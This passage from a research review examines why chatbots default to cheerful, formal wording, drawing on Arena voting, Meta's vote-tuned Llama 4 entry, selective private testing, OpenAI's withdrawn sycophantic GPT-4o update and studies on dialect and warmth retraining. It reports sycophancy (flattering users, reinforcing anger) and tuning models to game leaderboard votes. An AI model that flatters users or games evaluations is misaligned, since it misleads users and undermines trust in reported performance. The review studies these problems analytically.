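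Caoui also estimated that the benefit people get from chatbots grew by 38–54% between July 2024 and July 2025, and attributed about 40% of that growth to style rather than to more capable models. That would give companies a strong reason to work on style. But "style" includes the length of the answers, which doubled between the two periods, so tone must account for a smaller share. Arena visitors are also more interested in technology than most chatbot users, and over a fifth of their requests are about programming or mathematics.

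### Llama 4 Maverick and private testing

Meta provided the clearest case of a developer adapting a model to the Arena. In April 2025 it entered "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which differed from the version of Llama 4 Maverick that people could download. After complaints, LMArena, as the site was by then called, published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, it described the entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena also added the downloadable version to the site and announced changes to its rules.

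The statement does not explain how Meta customized the model or mention tone. However, Chen and colleagues name this entry as one of the models known for their emotional appeal, and it fell in the ranking when their regression controlled for style and sentiment. The episode shows that a developer was willing to tune a model for votes, and suggests that the tuning made its tone more expressive.

By privately testing many versions of a model, a company can select a tone without designing one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million Arena contests involving 243 models. It found that a few companies, including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, could test many unreleased versions on the site and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 in one month before it released Llama 4.

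Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result. If 27 equally good versions of a model each receive a score with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. When the versions also differ in tone, the tone that voters like best is more likely to win, even if nobody at the company asked for it.

Companies can also train on what they learn from the votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 30%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

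That experiment shows that a model can learn to please Arena voters, but Singh and colleagues did not measure whether the model became more cheerful or less formal. The experiment also does not show that Google or OpenAI trained on their data in this way. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these companies and had its own models on the leaderboard. The paper discloses this connection.

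### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is better evidence about a company's own users. It explains what went wrong with a new version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing on 28 April because it was too sycophantic.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

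An added signal can reverse the result if it has enough weight. Suppose that a flattering answer scores one point below a frank one on the main signal and two points above it on users' ratings. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the ratings 20%, the flattering answer loses by 0.4 points (−0.8 + 0.4). If the weights are 60% and 40%, it wins by 0.2 (−0.6 + 0.8). These numbers are invented because OpenAI did not publish its weights.

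Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, their choices between answers and how they used the product. These results were good, and so were most of the automatic test results. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI released the model anyway because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

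This is direct evidence that user ratings can influence both how a model is trained and whether it is released. It is weaker evidence that thumbs-up data caused the flattery, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI has not published a comparison in which only the ratings differ. The company calls its explanation an early assessment.

By OpenAI's account, the updated model flattered people and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and reinforced negative emotions. A model that agrees with an angry user may write angry text, so training a model to please users can increase negative wording as well as positive wording.

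OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The Arena has a similar weakness. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, about 70% of votes are the first that a visitor casts in a session, so they mostly reflect first impressions. Few voters stay long enough to see repeated praise for their questions, which may be pleasant at first but tiresome by the tenth time.

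### Announced changes of tone

Companies also change tone openly. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and the announcement of OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) record a series of adjustments to ChatGPT, some of which reversed earlier ones:

| Date | Announced change |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | More emojis, perhaps especially when the user writes with them |
| March 2025 | Fewer emojis and simpler formatting |
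| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 "warmer by default and more conversational" |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational and better at adapting its tone |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant "more measured and grounded in tone" |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant with fewer caveats, then fewer teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…" |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant more natural in everyday conversation, with fewer bullet points |

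The first release of GPT-5.5 Instant, earlier in May, also used fewer emojis, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026). ChatGPT moved to GPT-6 in October 2026. The announcement in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* covered the format of answers, which can now include diagrams and interactive tools, but not their tone.

Users' reactions prompted several of these changes. OpenAI made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" after people complained that it felt cold, according to ARY News' *OpenAI adds warmth and emoji sliders to ChatGPT personalization* (2025). The company also brought back GPT-4o for a time because some users preferred its style, although GPT-5 was more capable. Axios reported in *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) that users had "openly rebelled" when ChatGPT's personality changed. OpenAI also attributes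 the changes of March 2026 to user feedback.

The notes describe what OpenAI intended but don't measure the result. In August 2024, the company released a version of GPT-4o that users tended to prefer, while admitting that it could not say exactly how the answers differed. A developer that does this is choosing a style because users like it, without being able to say exactly what the style is.

Not all of these changes involved training. OpenAI called the January 2026 change a "Personality System Prompt Update", so someone comparing the product before and after that date could find a change of tone that training did not cause.

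Caoui measured the answers themselves for Google and Anthropic. Google's newer models were more upbeat and assertive than its older ones, while Anthropic's stayed about the same in both respects. Anthropic's models used more complex words over time, whereas OpenAI's became easier to read. The measurements end in July 2025, so they don't cover later Gemini and Claude models. Caoui quotes a statement from Anthropic that "each Claude model has a unique character" and that some users find particular models especially compelling.

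### Warmth by design

When a company says it wants a warmer chatbot and then releases one, the warmth is almost certainly deliberate. OpenAI has said it designed ChatGPT's default personality to be "useful, supportive, and respectful". In October 2025, it added examples of empathetic replies to people in distress to its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. That month it also updated GPT-5, training the model to use supportive language with such users while directing them to help from people.

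The Model Spec also limits warmth. It discouraged sycophancy before the failed April 2025 update, and its October 2025 version discourages language that could make users emotionally dependent on the assistant. OpenAI therefore intended its models to be supportive but did not intend the update's flattery. Both supportive language and flattery could raise a count of positive words, so the count alone cannot show whether OpenAI intended the change.

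These intentions mostly concern how a chatbot should speak to its user, so they do not explain why a model told to correct only the grammar of an essay would add praise for self-driving cars. A person may welcome sympathy from a chatbot after a bad day but not want it to add sympathy to their emails.

### Casual replies and formal drafts

Votes and ratings do not consistently favour formality. The sample "very positive" answer from the Arena study is cheerful and informal. It calls a question about an actor's dog "very specific and delightful", uses emojis throughout and ends with "Happy fact-hunting!"

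In OpenAI's examples, GPT-5.1 also uses more casual language than the older model. Asked to explain two baseball statistics, the older model began with "Here's the clean, no-nonsense explainer you want", and the newer one with "Nice, nerd stat time" and a cap emoji. When a user worried about having spilled coffee before a meeting, the older model wrote that it was "really sorry that happened". The newer one, which OpenAI presents as warmer and more empathetic, began "Hey — no, they didn't." A score based on counting polite words would probably be higher for the older reply.

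OpenAI chose these examples to show off the change, so they may not be typical. The users in them also wrote casually, which could explain the chatty replies. But the model may be equally chatty with everyone, since Kou and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 barely adapted to informal requests.

Leaderboard votes and most of OpenAI's announcements concern the tone of a chatbot's own replies, whereas the rewriting experiments measured text that a model writes on someone else's behalf. A model can be casual in its replies and still write formally for other people. OpenAI had twice announced a more conversational ChatGPT before GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, but in van Nuenen's experiment GPT-5.4 still changed "I can't stop crying" to "I cannot stop crying".

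## What prompts and retraining can undo

Changing a model's prompts or training can help explain its style. If a single instruction makes a tuned model write informally, training left that ability in place and changed only the default. If different training data change the default, the data affect the model's style. But a successful fix doesn't identify the original cause, because new data can make a model casual even if the old data didn't make it formal.

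### Asking a model to seem human

Kleinberg, Zegers and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models*, had people and GPT-4 write advice to a friend whose relationship was in trouble. For half of the model's texts and about half of the people's, the researchers added an instruction that readers would guess whether a person or an AI had written the advice, and that the goal was to pass as a person. Other participants then rated each text from 1 (definitely AI) to 5 (definitely human).

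The instruction raised GPT-4's average rating by 39% and people's by only 3%. In later experiments with the same task, some using GPT-4o, the models' ratings rose by 17–41%. Readers still rated people's advice as more human but found the two much harder to tell apart. In the first experiment, the chance that a human text had a higher rating than a model's fell from about 83% to 62%.

The table shows how the models' advice changed under this instruction, according to LIWC.

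| Category | Cohen's d |
|---|---|
| Chat language ("lol", "haha") | +2.34 |
| Conversational words ("yeah", "okay") | +1.86 |
| First-person singular pronouns | +1.31 |
| Words of more than six letters | −2.47 |
| Affiliation words | −1.41 |
| Positive tone | −1.06 |

The models could still write informally, so a lost ability does not explain their formal default. Positive tone and affiliation words both fell, even though the instruction didn't mention cheerfulness or friendliness. The greeting alone may explain some of this decline, since the models dropped "dear friend" and often began with "hey".

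These figures only compare the models' advice with and without the instruction, so the models may have written "lol" more often than people do. Kleinberg and colleagues do give human figures for vocabulary. They ranked words from most to least common, so a higher average rank means rarer words. The instruction lowered the models' average from 1,216 to 1,016. People who had not received the instruction averaged 719, so it closed about 40% of the gap. The models made slightly fewer spelling mistakes with the instruction than without it.

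When the researchers told GPT-4o to show empathy, readers found its advice more empathetic but rated it less human (2.62 instead of 3.02). Perhaps they recognized the usual sequence of validation and reassurance.

In van Nuenen's rewriting experiment, an instruction to preserve the author's voice was less effective, reducing the overall shift by about a third. The tasks differ, since a rewrite has to preserve a particular person's style, while GPT-4 only had to sound like someone, not anyone in particular.

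### Asking for a dialect by name

OLMo-2 7B can still write African American English when asked. Kou and colleagues found the same for two other tuned models, and also tested Singlish. They told each model which variety the user was writing in and asked for a reply in the same variety. They compared each dialect feature's rate in the replies with its rate in authentic text. They counted any rate above the authentic one as 100%, so a model could not make up for missing grammatical features by repeating "ain't".

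| Model after preference tuning | African American English, on request | By default | Singlish, on request | By default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 57% | 0.9% | 29% | 0.2% |
| Tülu-3 8B | 59% | 0.9% | 25% | 0.7% |
| OLMo-3 7B | 41% | 1.5% | 39% | 0.6% |

The percentages measure only how often the features occur, and a reply full of correct dialect features can still be a poor imitation of a speaker.

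A vaguer instruction, "Match the user's style and register", hardly helped. It raised OLMo-2 7B's convergence ratio from 0.001 to 0.003 for African American English and from 0.058 to 0.104 for British spelling. Telling the model that it was an assistant from the user's community worked slightly better, but raised the ratio for African American English to only 0.008. Users apparently have to name the dialect they want, which few would think of doing.

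### Asking for a particular emotion

Sahler and Jentzsch (2025), in *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Strategies for Sentiment Control in AI-Generated Texts*, tested whether prompts can change the emotion of a text. They first put 80 questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo without mentioning emotion and used a classifier to label the emotion of each answer. Of the 40 answers to factual questions, 38 were neutral. Of the 40 to more open questions, 21 were joyful, 17 neutral, one angry and one fearful. These results fit the complaint about cheerful chatbots, although the study did not compare the model's answers with people's answers to the same questions.

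They then asked for six versions of every answer, each expressing a different emotion: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness or surprise. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the classifier's labels match the requested emotions.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Best prompt without examples | 0.739 |
| Six examples written by a person | 0.785 |
| Six examples written by a model | 0.605 |
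| Prompt asking the model to explain its reasoning | 0.533 |
| Fine-tuning on 96 examples | 0.743 |

A plain instruction was therefore almost as effective as fine-tuning, and it reduced factual accuracy less. The fine-tuned model answered about 90% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 97.5% for the model with the best prompts. Although the model's default tone was joyful, it could express disgust or sadness without retraining.

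The advantage of human examples is less certain. Sahler and Jentzsch tried many prompts on the same questions and kept the best one, which tends to overstate that prompt's score. A different set of human examples, also one for each emotion, scored only 0.645. The study tested strong, named emotions, so its results don't show how well a prompt would make a subtler change, such as making a thank-you letter a little less gushing.

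### Editing the draft by hand

People can also restore their own style by editing. Baumler, Bao and colleagues tested this in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, a preregistered study (the researchers recorded their hypotheses in advance) with 81 participants. Each participant chose six kinds of writing in which personal style mattered, such as wedding vows, a eulogy or an apology. They wrote two without help. For the other four, they gave OpenAI's o4-mini some details and edited its draft to sound like themselves.

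The researchers measured style with a model trained to recognize authorship, which gives similar scores to texts by the same writer. Editing moved the drafts toward the participant's unaided writing by about half a standard deviation, and brought each draft closer to its editor's style than to other participants' styles. Some participants added contractions, changed "assistance" to "help", and cut a phrase about boundless generosity down to "an amazing man". Others added religious language, British spelling or clichés.

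The edited texts were still about 1.4 standard deviations closer to model-written text than to the participants' unaided writing. They were also more similar to one another than the unaided texts were. Yet participants rated the edited drafts as just as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone. Afterwards, 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to edit a model's draft for such tasks in future.

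The gap may be smaller than the measurements suggest. Participants wrote their unaided texts for different tasks, and a person's apology may not sound much like their wedding vows. The details were also invented, and people might edit more carefully if a bride or a grieving family were going to hear the result. But participants' satisfaction is not good evidence that the model's style is gone. Editing seems to remove the phrases people notice but leave more general features of that style.

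### Retraining for casual conversation

Retraining changes a model's default output, whereas prompts and editing change one text at a time. In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) used preference tuning to make models more conversational. They started with transcripts of Turing tests, in which a judge chats with a person and a machine and has to identify the person. GPT-5 compared the conversations and suggested traits that distinguished people from machines. The researchers used 16 of these traits to build a score for how human a conversation sounds.

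The researchers then had several models write conversations for 1,800 invented characters and paired a higher-scoring conversation with a lower-scoring one for the same character. Direct preference optimization (DPO) on 7,175 of these pairs raised the score of all seven models they tuned, which ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. In the model they examined most closely, the largest change was toward brief, casual replies that don't over-explain. In a separate test, people chatted with two models side by side and more often chose a model tuned this way as the more human one. Their choices are better evidence than the score, because the training aimed directly at raising the score.

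Preference tuning reduced informal matching in all ten lineages that Kou and colleagues followed, but here the same kind of training made models more casual. Whether the method makes models more or less formal therefore depends on which answers are marked as preferred in the training data. In *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models*, Çalık and Akkus (2025) also used DPO to make formal, impersonal replies more conversational, but with artificial training data.

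In the score from Hasan and colleagues, brevity and small typing errors raise a text's score, but slang and emojis slightly lower it once the other traits are taken into account. A model could therefore become more casual and sound more human without using more slang.

### Adding dialect to the preference data

Kou and colleagues retrained a model to test whether it would match its users' dialects if its preference data rewarded matching. They started from the supervised fine-tuned version of OLMo-2 1B and repeated its preference tuning on 120,000 of the original pairs, plus added pairs in which the user wrote in African American English or Singlish. The two answers in each added pair had the same content, but the preferred one was in the user's dialect and the rejected one was in Standard English. In control runs, both answers in the added pairs were in Standard English.

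To check that the model had learned more than a list of forms, the researchers left some features of each dialect out of the added pairs and measured the convergence ratio on those features.

| Added pairs | Share of all pairs | Ratio with dialect pairs | Ratio with control pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.001 | – |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 0.001 | – |
| 5,000 | 4% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 20,000 | 14% | 0.005 | 0.003 |
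| 60,000 | 33% | 0.047 | 0.005 |

The smallest addition roughly equals the share of dialect in the original data, where the researchers' software flagged fewer than 1% of the requests. The three smallest amounts had no clear effect. Only adding 60,000 pairs did, and the researchers decided to test that amount after registering their plans. Matching then rose in all four training runs, but one run gained at least three times as much as any of the others.

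In the successful runs, the model learned to use dialect, but not how much to use or with whom. Replies to users who wrote in Standard English contained between 0.1 and 1.06 dialect features per 100 words, compared with none in the control runs. Replies to Singlish users contained from 1.07 to 9.47 times as many of the trained features as the users' own messages, while replies to users of African American English contained less than half as many as those users' messages.

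This experiment shows that preference data can change which variety a model uses, but not that a shortage of dialect caused the original default, since adding a realistic amount made no difference. None of the added pairs rewarded ordinary informality, such as contractions or "yeah", so restoring it might take more or less data than dialect did.

Post-training doesn't always lead to Standard English, either. When users wrote in Nigerian Pidgin, the five commercial chatbots in the study had convergence ratios between 0.116 and 0.502, far higher than those of any tuned open model. The researchers don't know what in the chatbots' training was responsible.

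### Rewarding the right amount

Because the added pairs always rewarded dialect and never restraint, Kou and colleagues designed "calibrated accommodation pairs", which penalize three faults. For each request, they prepared three versions of the same answer: a standard one, one with about as much dialect as the user's message, and an exaggerated one with dialect features in every sentence.

| Fault | User writes in | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
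|---|---|---|---|
| Matching too little | Dialect | Matched | Standard |
| Matching too much | Dialect | Matched | Exaggerated |
| Matching where it is not wanted | Standard English | Standard | Exaggerated |

Half of the calibrated pairs address the first fault, and a quarter address each of the others. The calibrated pairs made up a third of the training pairs, as in the 60,000-pair experiment. The next table compares their results for OLMo-2 1B with those of the earlier, one-sided pairs.

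| Measure | Control | One-sided pairs | Calibrated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence ratio, features not in the pairs | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.176 |
| Dialect features per 100 words for users of Standard English | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| Singlish features, as a multiple of the user's rate | 0 | 2.59 | 0.79 |
| African American English features, as a multiple of the user's rate | 0 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
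| Dialect features per 100 words when the user asks for Standard English | 0 | 0.96 | 0.68 |

The calibrated pairs increased matching without adding dialect to replies for users of Standard English. They did not detectably lower performance on tests of following instructions and solving mathematics problems.

The calibration did not cause the higher convergence ratio, however. When the researchers rebuilt the one-sided pairs with the newer software they had used for the calibrated ones, the gain over the control was 0.201, slightly more than the calibrated pairs' 0.173. But with the rebuilt pairs, the Singlish replies contained over ten times as many features as the user's messages, and the benefit of calibration is that it limits this excess.

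The retraining method met only two of the five criteria the researchers had set in advance. The retrained model still used dialect when users explicitly asked for Standard English, which is a serious fault in an assistant. It also underused African American English and adjusted poorly to how much dialect each message contained. On a larger model, Qwen3 8B, the method raised the convergence ratio by only 0.017, below the researchers' minimum of 0.02, while the one-sided pairs raised it by 0.154.

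The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Without the penalty for matching too much, the gain rose to 0.583, but the model used over seven dialect features per 100 words when users had asked for Standard English. Without the pairs for users of Standard English, the gain almost disappeared. Training the model to imitate the matched answers, rather than to prefer them over others, produced no gain. That model then went through preference tuning on standard answers, which may have erased what it had learned from the examples.

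### Retraining against positivity

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have retrained a model specifically to use less positive wording and then measured its wording. The closest, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), used supervised fine-tuning to train five models on 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations, rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. All five became warmer, mostly within two passes through the data. This shows that example answers alone can make a model warmer, which earlier evidence had only suggested.

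Warmth made the models less accurate. Their error rates on factual and medical questions rose by about 7 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief. To check whether fine-tuning itself caused the increase, the researchers also trained two of the models on "cold" versions of the replies, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models.

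A developer could therefore probably make a chatbot less warm without making it much less accurate. But the study used cold training to check accuracy and did not test whether it made wording less positive. The study's measure of warmth can't show this either. It compares how likely a text is to follow "The friend said" and "The stranger said", so a casual message can score as warmer than a formal one even if it is no more cheerful.

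Ordinary preference tuning may already reduce sentiment in some tasks. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) reports that DPO reduced sentiment in summaries by 25–30%, and that PPO, a reinforcement-learning method often used in RLHF, reduced it by 30–40%. This shift toward neutral would weaken complaints as well as praise.

The counterexamples that *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used to weaken reward models' taste for jargon and vagueness did not cover cheerfulness.

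### Is matching desirable?

A model that can match how its users write need not always do so. Imitating a dialect can reduce its speakers to a stereotype, and Kou and colleagues warn that the training which produced the most Singlish risks caricature. They leave it to the people who speak a dialect to decide when a model should use it.

Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans what they would want in seven situations, including customer service, email and text messages. Most wanted either mainstream English or an option to switch between it and African American English. They preferred mainstream English for email and were more open to African American English in casual settings. Automatic matching was more acceptable in text messages than elsewhere. Calibrated pairs train a model to match automatically, so even if the training worked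 perfectly, the model would do something many of these participants had not chosen.

In the same study, 228 Black Americans judged short continuations of interviews and tweets without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They found the models' African American English about as authentic as transcripts of real speech, and not mocking or offensive, so bad imitations alone do not explain their reluctance. The prompts included authentic examples, which may explain why these models did better than those that overused "ain't" in Dunlap and McCoy's experiment.

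Users may respond differently to a chatbot that speaks to them in dialect. In Finch, Paek and colleagues' *Finding A Voice* (2025), speakers of African American English rated chatbots whose replies had the same content in different varieties of English. They often rated written replies in African American English lower than those in Standard English, but in speech they favoured an African American voice with subtle dialect features. The written versions with the strongest dialect contained more than three respellings per reply to suggest pronunciation, and such spellings can easily look like mockery.

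Ordinary informality carries less risk of stereotyping, because slang and contractions don't belong to one community in the same way. But a casual message is still weak evidence of the style its writer wants. Someone who types "need an email to my landlord abt the boiler asap lol" might like a casual reply, but probably doesn't want "lol" in the email.
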